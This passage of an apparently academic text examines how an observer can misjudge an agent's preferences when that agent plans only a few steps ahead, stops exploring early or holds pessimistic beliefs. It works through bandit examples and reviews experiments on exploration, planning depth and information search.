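| 3 | 99% | 17.9 |

The true value is 12 throughout. The observer would still be wrong if she also estimated α, because an agent choosing at random would hardly ever refuse ten times in a row. She would conclude from the consistent refusals that the agent makes few mistakes and loves chocolate.

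Adding the true explanation to her list does not help much. An agent with *c* = 12 and C_g = 1 (the true explanation) refuses ten times in a row with probability 62%, while an optimal agent with *c* = 18 (the false one) does so with probability 87%. The ten refusals therefore favour the false explanation by 1.4 to 1, which is almost no evidence.

### A first try that comes late

Suppose instead that she takes chocolate five times and then tries the other arm. Without noise, an optimal agent never does this, because if exploring was not worthwhile with ten pulls left, it is even less worthwhile with five. An update-myopic agent behaves optimally in this problem, so she never does it either. The reward-myopic agent also never does it, because her threshold never rises.

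Noise is one explanation for a late first try. The agent with *c* = 12, C_g = 1 and α = 0.5 has a 38% chance of trying the unknown arm at least once in ten pulls. Another explanation is that her beliefs changed, perhaps because a friend recommended the other arm. With five pulls left, an optimal agent who values chocolate at 17 will try it once she thinks champagne is more than 53% likely. A sophisticated hyperbolic discounter can also start late, as the diner did in the opening section. A late first try is therefore good evidence against the two simplest models, but it is consistent with several others.

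After that first try, her planning bound no longer matters, because one pull reveals what the arm gives and every agent then takes the better of two known prizes. If the arm gives champagne and she stays with it, *c* must be below 20, and an observer who had settled on 25 must abandon that estimate. More choices can correct the observer's mistake in this case, but only once the agent has tried the arm she was avoiding.

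### Runs of different length

The observer does better if she watches the same agent in runs of different lengths. An optimal agent with *c* = 12 explores at the start only in runs of four or more pulls, since the threshold is 11.3 with three pulls left and 12.6 with four. An agent with *c* = 12 and C_g = 1 compares 12 with 6 and never explores. The table shows the first choice in each run, without noise.

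| Agent | 3 pulls | 10 pulls | 100 pulls |
|---|---|---|---|
| *c* = 12, optimal | chocolate | unknown arm | unknown arm |
| *c* = 12, C_g = 1 | chocolate | chocolate | chocolate |
| *c* = 18, optimal | chocolate | chocolate | unknown arm |
| *c* = 25, optimal | chocolate | chocolate | chocolate |

An observer can't distinguish the second agent from the third with ten pulls, but can with a hundred. The second and fourth still look alike. An observer who assumes optimality will infer that the second agent likes chocolate more as the run gets longer, although her tastes have not changed. Refusing implies a value above 12.6 in a run of four, above 16.2 in a run of ten, and above 19.5 in a run of a hundred.

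Runs of a single pull avoid this problem because no agent has later pulls to plan for. Every agent compares *c* with 20 times the chance of champagne. If the observer can vary that chance and tell the agent what it is, an agent with *c* = 12 will switch to the unknown arm when the chance passes 60%, whatever her planning bound. The observer can therefore infer the value of chocolate without assuming anything about planning, and then use the long runs to learn about planning. For the agent with C_g = 1, the single pulls give a value of 12, which contradicts the value above 19.5 that the long run would imply if she planned optimally.

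The observer cannot identify the bound exactly from the long runs. At *c* = 12, agents with C_g of 1, 2 or 3 never explore, whatever the length of the run, and agents with C_g of 4 or more all behave like the optimal agent. To distinguish between agents within each group, the observer would have to vary the value of the known prize.

Longer runs also make it less plausible that pessimism alone explains the agent's behavior. An optimal agent with *c* = 12 refuses to explore in a run of ten only if she thinks the chance of champagne is below 13%. In a run of a hundred, she has to think it is below 1.5%. Impatience is harder to rule out, because an exponential discounter who multiplies value by less than about 0.71 for each pull of delay would also refuse in runs of any length. But if the pulls are seconds apart, probably few people are that impatient.

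### When one choice outweighs eight

The same contrast between repeated and informative choices appears with agents that have inconsistent time preferences. After eight waits in the procrastination problem from the previous section, the probability of last-minute work was 0.005 under the textbook's optimal model and about 0.2 under the wider model, which allows for naive discounting.

The priors explain most of the gap. Doing the work costs 1, and the reward is equally likely to be 0.5, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 or 8, so both observers start with a high probability that the reward exceeds the cost. Leaving noise aside, an optimal agent with a reward of 2 or more works on the first day, so after a single wait the only possible reward is 0.5, which is too low for anyone to work. With noise, the optimal observer can also explain the wait by a person who values the reward highly but chooses almost at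 random. Such a person waits about half the time, so each further wait roughly halves the probability of that explanation.

The wider model also has five equally likely discount rates, *k* = 0, 0.5, 1, 2 and 4, giving 40 combinations of reward and discount rate. A hand calculation, again without noise, leaves 16 combinations in which the agent waits all eight times. The agent then does the work in four of these and never does it in the other twelve. The probability of last-minute work is therefore 0.25, close to the textbook's figure, which includes noise. The eight waits are no evidence against the four combinations that produce procrastination, because a procrastinator also waits every time.

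When the person does the work, the wider observer keeps only those four combinations, with rewards of 4, 6, 7 and 8. Her average estimate of the reward rises from about 3 to about 6. The optimal observer has no noise-free agents left, so she has to conclude that the person is erratic. Both observers learn more from the last choice than from the previous seven, because it is the first for which their remaining explanations predict different choices.

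Similarly, in Evans and colleagues' three restaurant trips, the walker ate at the café only once, but the model gave a probability of 0.59 that she preferred it because of the detour she took that time. A model without time inconsistency has to treat the detour as an error, which makes its predictions of her future choices vague. When the researchers made heavy noise less probable in the prior, the probability that she preferred the café rose above 0.59. The conclusion therefore depends on how readily the observer accepts error as an explanation.

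### People who don't yet know what they like

So far the agent has known how much she values each prize and has been unsure only which prize she will get. People are often unsure of their own tastes too. In 1996 the economist Charles Plott proposed what he called the discovered preference hypothesis, which says that people have stable preferences but have to discover them through experience. On this view, early choices can be inconsistent because the chooser is still learning what she prefers, and her choices should become more consistent as she gets feedback.

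*Preference Discovery* (Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig, 2018) reviews experiments that fit this pattern. One concerns the Allais paradox, in which people's choices between gambles violate expected-utility theory. Repeating the choices reduced these violations only when people received feedback. In other experiments, the gap between what people would pay for an object and what they would accept to part with it shrank with repetition. This evidence is only suggestive, because feedback can also teach people how the experiment works.

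Delaney and colleagues then ask whether the learning is ever complete. They imagine a consumer with stable tastes who starts with only a guess about how much she likes each good. If she eats a reasonable amount of something, she learns exactly how much she likes it and never forgets. She is rational, looks ahead, and will sacrifice some enjoyment today to learn something useful later. They made these assumptions favorable to learning so that any failure to learn would be more striking.

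A consumer can still fail to learn what she likes, because trying a new good, such as a new fruit, means giving up the best alternative. If she expects the fruit to be better than an option she can always have, she will eventually try it, provided she lives long enough. If she expects it to be worse, she will try it only when the possible gain from later enjoyment exceeds the loss today. She is less likely to try it if she is impatient, risk-averse, poor or near the end of her life, or if the fruit is expensive or seldom on sale. In time she stops trying new things and her choices become stable, but she may never taste something she would have loved.

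The consumer is not stopping early in the sense used so far, because she would lose more than she would gain by searching further. But an observer who assumes she knows her own tastes will mistake her guesses for her tastes, and will grow more confident each time she repeats the same purchase.

The errors that remain also tend to be guesses that are too low. Suppose two fruits are both worth 70 to her and bread is worth 65. She guesses 80 for the first fruit and 60 for the second, so her average error is zero. If she tries only what looks better than bread, she tries the first fruit and corrects her guess to 70. She never tries the second, so her average error becomes −5 and stays there however often she shops.

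### An experiment with imaginary fruit

Delaney and colleagues tested the theory online with 646 people. In each round, participants had a small budget to spend on bread, which was always worth 65 points, and on whichever of ten invented fruits were available. The fruits' true values ranged from 50 to 80 points and differed from person to person. Participants saw a starting guess for each fruit, equal to its true value plus a random error of up to 25 or up to 49 points. Once they bought one unit of a fruit, its true value replaced the guess. Some people played 10 rounds and others 20, and they earned money for their points.

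Choices became more stable as the rounds went on. In the longer game, players replaced an average of about one guessed value per round with the true value in rounds 2 to 6, compared with 0.03 in round 20. Of the 299 people who played it, 289 tried nothing new in the last round. Reversals, in which someone's choice contradicted an earlier one, became less common after round 5.

| By the last round | 10 rounds | 20 rounds |
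|---|---|---|
| Had tried every good | 16% | 50% |
| Had tried every good better than bread | 26% | 58% |
| Had tried every good that looked better than bread | 59% | 89% |
| Had no obvious reason to explore, but were missing something better than bread | 35% | 33% |
| Earnings as a share of the best possible | 91% | 95% |

The fourth row matters most for inferring preferences from stable choices. About a third of participants had tried everything that looked better than bread but had missed at least one fruit that actually was better. Their beliefs had also become too pessimistic. The average error fell from close to zero in round 1 to −2.9 points at the end of the short game and −2.0 at the end of the long one.

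A 20-round experiment can't establish Delaney and colleagues' conclusion that losses from undiscovered tastes can last forever. People who know the game is about to end have good reason to stop exploring, and an optimal agent also stops as her pulls run out. The losses were also small by the end. The experiment does show that people stop exploring before they have corrected all their errors, and that the remaining errors go in the predicted direction, even when a single purchase reveals everything about a good.

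Participants also fell short of the rational consumer in the theory. In 21% of choices, they took a good they had tried before even though another available good, whose value they also knew, was worth more. Most of these mistakes were small. Their exploration did not fully match forward-looking planning either. Those with 20 rounds had more to gain from early exploration than those with 10, but they did not try more goods in the first round. They did explore faster in later rounds. Someone who looked only one round ahead would have ignored the length of the game, so participants' planning seems to fall between that and the ideal.

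The results also limit when to apply the advice from Abdel Sadek and colleagues, in the previous section, to give an agent's later choices more weight. That advice suits a learner whose mistakes disappear over time, but if a learner has stopped exploring, its later choices can still be wrong even though they are steadier.

### When learning stops for good

In the extreme case, which bandit theorists call incomplete learning, an agent with unlimited time has a positive probability of choosing the best option only a finite number of times. Michael Rothschild described an early example in 1974. A shopkeeper can charge one of two prices and doesn't know how customers will respond to either. Even if he experiments optimally, he may end up charging the less profitable price forever. Monica Brezzi and Tze Leung Lai extended the result to a wide class of bandit problems in 2000. Delaney and colleagues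 point out that learning is incomplete in these problems because the agent discounts the future, whereas in their own model it is incomplete because of the cost of sampling.

In a simple example of how learning stops, an agent chooses repeatedly between a safe arm that pays 0.45 every time and a risky arm that pays 1 with a probability of either 0.6 or 0.4. She initially considers the two probabilities equally likely, so the risky arm's expected reward is 0.5, and she tries it first even if she considers only the next pull. Her belief then depends only on the number of failures minus the number of successes. If she considers only the next pull, she continues when failures are two ahead, because she still expects 0.46 from the risky arm. When they are three ahead, she expects 0.446 and switches to the safe arm. Her belief then stays fixed because she sees no more results from the risky arm.

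If the risky arm is in fact the good one, the probability that failures ever get three ahead is

$$\left(\frac{0.4}{0.6}\right)^3 = \frac{8}{27} \approx 30\%$$

An agent who looks further ahead tries the risky arm more times before giving up on it. If she stops only when failures outnumber successes by six, the probability of abandoning a good arm is about 9%. As long as she discounts the future at all, enough failures will make her give up, so this probability never reaches zero.

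Early good luck, unlike early bad luck, misleads her only temporarily. If the risky arm is bad but starts with a few successes, she keeps pulling it and eventually learns that it is bad. An observer who assumes that she knows both arms will see her take the safe arm thousands of times and grow more confident that it is better.

### Greedy choice in a population

Computer scientists call an agent that considers only the next pull "greedy". *Bandit Social Learning* (Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2023) proves general results about how often greedy choice fails. It models a population, such as the customers of a website with reviews. People arrive one at a time, see all the earlier results, choose once between two products and leave a result for the next person. Nobody has a reason to experiment for the benefit of later customers.

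At the start there are *N*₀ reviews of each product. Let Δ be the difference between the two products' true success rates. If everyone picks the product with the better average so far, then

$$P(\text{nobody ever picks the better product}) \;\ge\; \frac{A}{\sqrt{N_0}}\; e^{-B N_0 \Delta^2}$$

*A* and *B* are constants independent of the number of customers, and the result assumes that neither success rate is very close to 0 or 1. When the products are similar, the exponential factor is close to 1 and the guaranteed failure rate falls only with the square root of the number of initial reviews, so four times as many reviews halve it. Greedy choice can fail most obviously when every initial review of the better product is bad, but the probability of that falls much faster with the number of reviews. With a success rate of 0.6 and ten reviews, it is about 1 in 10,000.

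Failures can still occur if people are moderately optimistic or pessimistic about products with few reviews, or if they choose with some randomness within the range that the reviews leave plausible. Optimists help because they try products that others have given up on, and even a small share of optimists can greatly reduce the losses.

Most of this also applies to one person with a perfect memory who plans a single step at a time, since she makes the same choices as a line of greedy customers. It does not apply to a softmax chooser with a fixed α. Her errors keep her trying both arms, as in the section on short planning, so she eventually learns which is better.

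Looking a few steps ahead does not solve the problem either. In *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes*, Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins (2026) let each person make several choices in a row before the next person arrives, so everyone has some reason to explore for her own benefit. They also add a small cost for each choice and allow people to skip a turn. For any fixed number of choices per person, the population still gives up on the better option after finitely many tries with positive probability, and average losses grow in proportion to time. This holds whether people care about their total, best or worst reward.

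Exploration does not accumulate well from one person to the next, because each new person starts with the earlier discouraging results and has only a short time to benefit from proving them wrong. There are exceptions, such as when each option always gives the same result and people care only about the better of their two attempts. The first person then tries both options, which solves the problem.

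Banihashem and colleagues suggest that a single customer may behave like a series of such people, each exploring within one burst of activity and ignoring what comes after it. This resembles a planning bound, but a reward-myopic agent looks a full C_g steps ahead at every step, whereas a person near the end of a burst has little left to plan for. The theorem therefore suggests, but does not prove, that a longer bound would not guarantee learning for the reward-myopic agent.

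### Helping someone who is still learning

Some of these mistakes are tolerable when an observer only wants to predict the next choice, but not when she acts on the inferred utilities to help someone. Lawrence Chan, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues study this problem in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019), where a robot assists a person who is still finding out which arm she likes. The person learns from the rewards she receives. The robot sees which arms she chooses but not how rewarding they were, and it tries to maximize her total reward.

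A robot helping a person who is still learning her own tastes can make an early mistake permanent if it treats her choices as those of someone who already knows them. It has to model how she learns instead. Chan and colleagues give conditions under which this kind of help can succeed, and they find that a person who does better alone does not always do better with the robot. How well they do together also depends on how much her choices reveal about the rewards she has received.

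Suppose a person repeatedly chooses between two arms that give a reward of 1 with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, and nothing otherwise. She stays with an arm after a reward and switches after a failure. On her own, she never settles on one arm. She chooses the better arm only 60% of the time and averages 0.52 per pull, compared with 0.6 if she always chose it. An observer who assumed that she knew her tastes would infer a weak preference and a lot of noise. But a robot that knows her rule can infer every reward from her next move. It can then count each arm's successes, work out which arm is better and steer her to it.

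A person who settles on one arm after a few pulls may earn more when acting alone, but the robot then learns almost nothing new from her repeated choices. If she has settled on the wrong arm, the robot can find this out only by getting her to try the other arm again.

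## Experiments on how far ahead people plan

Psychologists can make joint inference easier by setting the payoffs themselves and asking participants to collect as many points as possible. Participants presumably prefer more points to fewer, so choices that still look inconsistent probably come from false beliefs, short-sighted planning or noise.

### A learning rule that looks one step ahead

Zhang and Yu (2013), in *Forgetful Bayes and myopic planning*, reanalysed bandit games that 451 people had played at the University of Amsterdam. Each person played 20 games of 15 pulls, with four arms to choose from. Every arm had a fixed chance of paying out, which differed from arm to arm. Zhang and Yu compared four rules for choosing an arm:

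- The optimal rule plans over all the remaining pulls.
- The knowledge-gradient rule is that of an update-myopic agent with C_m = 1, who expects to learn only from the next pull.
- The ε-greedy rule picks the arm that looks best now, except that with a fixed probability ε it picks another arm at random. It describes a reward-myopic agent with C_g = 1 who sometimes slips.
- Win-stay-lose-shift keeps an arm after a success and leaves it after a failure.

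Zhang and Yu paired each of the first three rules with two possible beliefs. A player might believe, correctly, that an arm's chance of paying out never changes during a game, or might believe that it can change at any moment and so give recent results more weight. They fitted each combination to 19 of each person's games and measured how much probability it gave to the person's choices in the remaining game.

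The knowledge-gradient rule with a belief in changing payoffs made the best predictions, significantly better than the optimal rule with either belief. Under this model, people acted as though an arm's payoffs changed about once every five pulls, even though the experimenters had told them this would not happen.

This is weaker evidence for update-myopia than it seems. When Zhang and Yu fitted the knowledge-gradient rule to a simulated optimal player, it gave that player's choices an average probability of over 90%, so the two rules rarely lead to different choices in this task. To save computing time, they also used the rate of change estimated for the knowledge-gradient rule in the optimal rule, which put the optimal rule at a disadvantage. When they fitted the models to each person separately, ε-greedy with a belief that payoffs change did nearly as well as the knowledge-gradient rule.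 ε-greedy matched people's early choices better and their later ones worse.

People also often left an arm that had just paid out, which an optimal player almost never does here and which short planning does not explain. Zhang and Yu attribute this extra exploration to the false belief that the arms keep changing. An observer who assumed that people's beliefs were correct would see it as fickleness.

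### Changing the number of choices ahead

If people plan ahead, they should explore more when they have more choices left in which to use what they learn. Ordinary bandit games make this hard to test, because people pull the good arms more often. The arms they know least about are therefore also the ones that have looked worst, so an observer can't easily tell whether someone chose an arm for information or for reward.

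Wilson, Geana and colleagues (2014), in *Humans Use Directed and Random Exploration to Solve the Explore–Exploit Dilemma*, avoided the problem with a design now called the horizon task. Students played 320 games with two slot machines. Each machine paid between 1 and 100 points, varying around its own fixed average with a standard deviation of 8. The experimenters chose the first four pulls of every game, so that a player saw either two results from each machine or one result from one and three from the other. The player then had either one or six free choices, and knew how many.

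The researchers analysed only the first free choice. Apart from a term for preferring the left or right machine, their model gives the probability of choosing machine *a* over machine *b* as

$$P(a) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\left[R_a-R_b+A\,(I_a-I_b)\right]/\sigma}}$$

*R* is the average number of points a machine has given so far. *I*ₐ − *I*_b is 1 if the player has seen less of *a*, −1 if she has seen less of *b*, and 0 if she has seen both equally. *A* is the information bonus, the number of points by which the less familiar machine's average can be lower while players still choose it half the time. σ measures the noise.

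People's first choices differed between the two kinds of game, whereas a reward-myopic agent with C_g = 1 would make the same first choice in both. With six choices ahead, people picked the less familiar machine half the time even when it had paid 8 points less on average. The information bonus was higher in the long games for 25 of 30 people, and the noise was higher for 28 of 30.

A longer bound doesn't fit well either. By hand calculation, looking two pulls ahead justifies a bonus of only about 1.3 points for a player with no prior expectations about the averages. An update-myopic player with C_m = 1 who counts all six pulls would have a bonus of about 3.9. Part of people's 8-point bonus could be a general liking for unfamiliar machines, but *The effect of atomoxetine on random and directed exploration in humans* (2017) points out that the games with one free choice control for this, because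 it would show up there too. Wilson and colleagues also calculated the optimal bonus and found that people's was, if anything, larger. Planning fewer steps ahead reduces the benefit of exploring, so it cannot explain exploring more than is optimal.

The extra noise is harder to interpret. An optimal player makes no random choices, but noise can lead a player with a short bound to useful discoveries, as in the earlier bandit examples. Wilson and colleagues suggest that people use randomness to compensate for errors in the information bonus, which is hard to calculate. If so, people respond to the horizon without planning all the way to it. A simpler possibility is that they take less care over one choice of six than over a single choice. In both cases, a person's noise depends on how many choices she has left, so modeling her with one fixed α will lead to misinterpreting some of her choices.

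Later studies with this task look at differences between people. *The dynamics of explore-exploit decisions suggest a threshold mechanism* (2025) reports that older adults show less random exploration. *Temporal discounting correlates with directed exploration but not with random exploration* (2020) links information seeking to how people value delayed rewards, so impatience may matter even in a game that lasts under a minute.

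### Pessimism about untried options

People may also avoid an unfamiliar option because they expect it to be bad. In *Why so gloomy?*, Guo and Yu (2018) tested this with 107 students, who each played 200 games. In each game, they chose 15 times among four fishing holes in one of four frozen lakes. Holes produced a fish 67% of the time on average in two of the lakes and 33% in the other two. Before fishing in each lake, participants read whether fish were plentiful there and saw sample catches from 20 places.

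At the end of each game, 32 of the participants estimated the success rate of any hole they had never tried. Their estimates were significantly too low in three of the four lakes and did not differ significantly between rich and poor lakes. Participants still earned almost as much as an optimal player would.

As in the diner's case, such pessimism can look like short planning. Someone at a rich lake may expect an untried hole to work 40% of the time. She will then stay at a hole that works half the time, although an untried one would probably be better even for her next attempt.

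The participants' stated estimates are open to doubt. People may understate the value of options they have passed over. Guo and Yu reply that this would not explain why the underestimation was larger in the rich lakes. But participants who gave the same middling estimate for every lake would produce that pattern too.

Expectations inferred from the choices themselves are better evidence, though they depend on the assumed model of learning. If people are assumed to believe that the holes can change, the inferred expectations are low and roughly equal across lakes, like the stated ones, but if people are assumed to believe that the holes are fixed, the inferred expectations rise and fall with the true averages. Guo and Yu prefer the first model because it predicted choices better, giving them an average probability of 42%, compared with 39% for the second model and 25% for guessing. Zhang and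 Yu's best model of the Amsterdam games also implies pessimism, with people expecting an untried arm to pay out about 38% of the time when the true average was 50%.

Guo and Yu suggest that low expectations of untried holes may be useful. In their simulations, a player who used a form of softmax choice and believed that payoffs change earned more if she underestimated untried holes, probably because this kept her from leaving a good one.

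Guo and Yu's data do not show whether people look ahead. The softmax rule depends only on the next reward, so they also tried a version that added a bonus for information, based on the knowledge gradient. The average probabilities were 42.48% without the bonus and 42.50% with it, an insignificant difference. Each version was the better predictor for 44 people, and the two tied for the remaining 19. Pessimism and short planning therefore remain rival explanations of why people avoid untried options in such games. This problem affects the horizon task less, because its players have seen at least one result from each machine before they choose.

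### Giving up on a plan after a large loss

Bandit experiments mix planning with learning. Huys, Eshel and colleagues (2012), in *Bonsai Trees in Your Head*, removed most of the learning by training 46 volunteers on a small map before testing how they planned. The map had six boxes, each with two buttons that led to two other boxes. Each move had a fixed payoff, which was a gain of 140 or 20 pence, a loss of 20 pence, or a large loss of 70, 100 or 140 pence, depending on the group. Participants started from a random box and had to find the most profitable sequence of between two and eight moves, with 256 possible sequences for eight moves.

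The researchers supposed that people work through a sequence in their heads and may stop at any point, treating whatever lies beyond as worth nothing. If *q* is the probability of stopping after a move, the value of taking action *a* in box *s* is

$$Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + (1-q)\,\max_{a'} Q(s',a'), \qquad q = \begin{cases} q_L & \text{after a large loss} \\ q_0 & \text{after any other move} \end{cases}$$

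*R*(*s*, *a*) is the immediate gain or loss, and *s*′ is the box the move leads to. If *q*_L and *q*₀ are equal, this is the same as exponential discounting, so choices in this task can't distinguish a general tendency to stop early from impatience. But impatience wouldn't explain a *q*_L higher than *q*₀, because it gives people no special reason to ignore what follows a loss.

Suppose one route loses 70 and then wins 140, and another wins 20 and then loses 20. Someone who plans fully values the first at 70 and the second at 0. Someone who stops thinking after a large loss more than half the time, but otherwise plans fully, often leaves the 140 out of the calculation. She therefore values the first route at less than 0 on average and tends to take the second, even though she wants the 140 as much as anybody else.

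A model of full planning gave the higher value to the action people took 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The best model, which allowed for stopping and one other influence, reached 91%. These figures would probably be lower for new choices, because Huys and colleagues calculated them from the same choices they used to fit the models. However, their comparison of the models penalised extra parameters. For 40 of the 46 people, the estimated *q*_L was higher than *q*₀.

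The experiment also showed the kind of inconsistency that this explanation is meant to account for. When people had only three moves to plan, they accepted a large loss to reach a larger gain that followed. When the same three-move problem came at the end of a five-move one, they tended to avoid the loss and missed the gain. The payoffs were identical, so an observer who assumed full planning would have to conclude that people now disliked the loss more or valued the gain less.

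People might avoid large losses simply because they dislike losses more than they like gains. A person who treated a loss of 100 as a loss of 240 would value a loss of 100 followed by a gain of 140 at −100, as if she had ignored the gain. But her estimate would rise if the gain were larger, whereas the estimate of someone who had stopped thinking at the loss would stay the same. When Huys and colleagues let the weights on gains and losses vary to fit the data, large losses counted about 1.4 times as much as equal gains, but adding a separate *q*_L still improved the fit.

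The other influence in the best model was attraction to boxes that had often led to rewards. From one box, people could either win 20, or lose 20 and move to a box from which they could win a large prize. With two or more moves left, people correctly chose the loss 90% of the time. With one move left, they could no longer reach the prize, yet they still chose the loss about 40% of the time. Someone who planned only a short way ahead would have taken the 20. These mistakes come from past experience with the box, so short-sighted planning cannot be the only cause of inconsistent choices, even in a task designed to study it.

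### When a short plan is the best plan

Calling such planning myopic suggests a mistake, but thinking takes time and effort. In one of the three-move problems, ignoring everything behind an initial large loss removes nearly half the work and still leaves one of the two best sequences. Callaway, van Opheusden and colleagues (2022), in *Rational use of cognitive resources in human planning*, turn this objection into a model. They define the best way of planning as the one that maximizes

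$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\,U(\text{plan}) - \sum_i \text{cost}(c_i)\Big]$$

where *U*(plan) is the utility of carrying out the resulting plan and each *c*ᵢ is one mental operation used to make it, such as considering what lies behind a particular move.

For example, suppose route A starts with a payoff of 4 and route B with 0. Each then leads to a second payoff that is equally likely to be *x* or −*x*, and a person can work out either second payoff at a cost of 1. If *x* is 3, knowing both second payoffs would improve her choice by only 0.5 on average, so she should look one step ahead and take A. If *x* is 10, working out A's second payoff gains her 3 on average, because half the time she learns that A is worth −6 in total and can switch to B, which is worth 0 on average. If A's second payoff is −10, she should also work out B's, which gains her another 2 on average. If it is 10, she should stop,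 because B can't be better. So she should plan only one step ahead when *x* is 3 but two when *x* is 10, even though her utilities and cost of thinking haven't changed.

Final choices reveal little about this process, since a person may choose the same option after careful thought or none. *A resource-rational analysis of human planning* (Callaway, Lieder and colleagues, 2018) therefore introduced a way to record each step of planning. In such tasks, the payoffs on a map stay hidden until the participant uncovers them with the mouse. The order in which she uncovers them shows which routes she considered, and the most distant payoff she looks at before moving directly measures her planning depth. The method can distinguish between models that predict the same final choice. However, uncovering a payoff is only a stand-in for thinking about it, and people may plan differently when all the payoffs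 are visible.

In the 2022 experiments, people adapted their planning to the environment, broadly as the optimal strategy would. No single simple rule described their planning as well as the optimal strategy did. One such rule, best-first search, always extends the route that looks most promising so far. It was close to optimal in some environments but not in others. People also deviated systematically from the optimal strategy, which Callaway and colleagues think may reflect mental limits missing from their model.

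Any short plan could be rational if thinking took enough effort, so the claim that a plan is rational can be tested only if that effort is measured separately or held constant while the environment changes, as in the example with *x*. Huys and colleagues' experiment partly tests this claim, because ignoring what came after a large loss did no harm in the group that could lose 140 and the most harm in the group that could lose 70. A model with separate settings for the three groups did no better than one with shared settings. Huys and colleagues conclude that people stop thinking by reflex, whether or not it is in their interest. But each group had only 15 or 16 people, so the experiment could have missed a moderate difference between groups.

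Short-sighted planning makes it harder for an observer to infer a person's utilities, whether the short plan is rational or a mistake. Assuming a fixed limit on how far ahead the person plans does not fully solve this problem, because they may think further ahead when the stakes change.

### Planning depth and practice

If a planning bound reflects what a person can work out, it should grow with skill. Chess is the traditional test, but its complexity makes planning depth hard to estimate, while many laboratory tasks are too small for anyone to plan very far. In *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023) used a game of intermediate complexity. Two players take turns placing pieces on a board with four rows and nine columns, and the first to get four in a row wins. The board is small, but *Disentangling the Component Processes in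 Complex Planning Impairments Following Ventromedial Prefrontal Lesions* (2025), which used the game with patients, estimates that there are about 1.2 × 10¹⁶ possible unfinished positions.

The researchers can infer how far ahead players plan here only from their moves, so they need a model of how planning depth affects moves. The model scores a position by how promising it looks, generates the possible next moves, scores the resulting positions, and continues from the more promising ones until it stops at random. The lower the stopping probability, the more it searches. Depth matters when a move looks good at first but lets the opponent win a few turns later. A player who regularly avoids such moves is probably searching deeply, and fitting the model to her moves gives a low stopping probability.

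In *Searching for answers*, Gobet and Waters (2023) summarise the finding that players search more deeply as they improve. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* (2026) uses estimates from people who had played four-in-a-row for hours, which correspond to a search about five moves deep. For people who are new to a game, it proposes a much shallower search and a simpler way of scoring positions.

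Gobet and Waters place the study in an older debate about whether experts mainly look further ahead or mainly recognise good patterns. It is hard to tell which from their moves alone, because a player who recognises a dangerous pattern can avoid a trap without imagining the moves that lead into it. The estimated planning depth therefore depends on how well the model captures what players see at a glance.

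Puzzles that require a known planning depth avoid some of this dependence. In *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* (2025), participants traced a path to collect all the gems on a grid without visiting any point twice. Always going to the nearest gem solves some puzzles but leads to a dead end in others, which require planning up to eight gems ahead. A person who reliably solves puzzles that require planning five gems ahead must be looking about that far ahead, unless she has found a shortcut the designers didn't anticipate.

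The effect of practice suggests that limited planning is at least partly a matter of skill. A preference for early rewards would not explain this effect, since a move that wins the game in five turns brings its reward within minutes. A beginner who walks into a trap and an expert who avoids it both want to win, but an observer who assumed both could plan equally far ahead could mistake the difference in skill for a difference in how much they care about winning.

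## Experiments on when people stop gathering information

In the planning experiments, people either were taught the payoffs beforehand or earned points while they learned. It is easier to tell whether people stop searching too soon when they search first and choose afterwards, and when the researcher knows what they give up for each piece of information.

### Acting as if each look-up were the last

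Gabaix, Laibson and colleagues describe the directed-cognition model, an economic model of short-sighted search, in *Costly Information Acquisition* (2006). The agent estimates how much each possible look-up would improve her choice if she had to choose immediately afterwards. She carries out the look-up with the highest gain relative to its cost, revises her estimates and repeats the process until no look-up seems worth its cost. She is an update-myopic agent with C_m = 1, except that she may treat several look-ups as a single step.

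In their first experiment, 129 Harvard students played ten games with three projects each. One project paid $1 for certain. Each of the others paid either a prize or nothing, and a student could pay $1 to find out which. She could investigate as many as she liked before taking one that she knew would pay. In one game, one of the uncertain projects paid $21 with probability 0.09 and the other paid $10 with probability 0.76.

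If *S* is the best payoff she has secured so far, *V* is a project's prize, *p* is its probability and *c* is the cost of investigating, the model gives the project a score of

$$G = p\,(V - S) - c$$

With *S* = 1, the long shot scores 0.80 and the likelier project 5.84, so a directed-cognition agent investigates the likelier project first. An optimal agent ranks projects by a different number, the sure payoff that would leave her indifferent between taking it and investigating:

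$$Z = V - \frac{c}{p}$$

This is 9.89 for the long shot and 8.68 for the other project, so she starts with the long shot. If it fails, she can still try the likelier project. If she started with the likelier project and found the $10, it would no longer be worth paying $1 for a 0.09 chance of gaining another $11.

The two rules gave different first moves in five of the ten games. In those games, 63% of first moves followed directed cognition and 34% followed the optimal rule. In the other five, 74% of first moves followed both.

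These results are weaker evidence against the optimal model than they seem. By hand calculation, an optimal agent earns an average of $7.11 after costs in the game above, and a directed-cognition agent earns $7.03. In the other four games the difference is between 2 and 10 cents, so students had almost nothing to gain from finding the right order. A cruder rule, which starts with whichever project has the higher expected payoff, also makes the same first move as directed cognition in all ten games. The experiment also provides little evidence about early stopping. A project's score *G* is positive exactly when *S* is below *Z*, so both agents stop at the same point.

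### Searching against the clock

In the second experiment, information took time to gather. The 388 students played games in which they chose among eight goods, each shown on a screen as a row of ten boxes. A good was worth the sum of its boxes, in cents. The first box in each row was open, and students could open the others one at a time with the mouse. Boxes further to the right varied less in value and so mattered less. In one part of the experiment, each game had its own limit of 10 to 49 seconds. In the other, students had 25 minutes to play as many games as they liked.

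The model lets the agent consider opening several boxes in a row as one step. Suppose the row differs from its best rival by *x* cents, and the boxes would change her estimate by a random amount with standard deviation σ. The expected gain from opening them is

$$w(x,\sigma) = \sigma\,\phi\!\left(\frac{x}{\sigma}\right) - |x|\,\Phi\!\left(-\frac{|x|}{\sigma}\right)$$

where φ is the height of the bell curve and Φ is the area to its left. In an example that Gabaix and colleagues give, a row is 51 cents behind the leader, and opening its next three boxes has a σ of 63.2. The gain is 7.5 cents, or 2.5 cents per box. Opening only the first box would gain 1.7 cents. An agent who considered one box at a time would therefore undervalue the row, for the same reason that the agent in the earlier two-signal problem never bought her first signal.

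Nobody could compute the optimal strategy for these games, because that would mean tracking 17 quantities at once. The experiment therefore shows how well directed cognition predicts behaviour, but not whether it predicts better than full rationality. When students controlled their own time, the number of boxes the model predicted they would open in each game had a correlation of 0.66 with the number they opened. For the simple satisficing rules that Gabaix and colleagues tried, the correlation was close to zero. The expected gain from further search was also the best predictor of when a student would move on to the next game.

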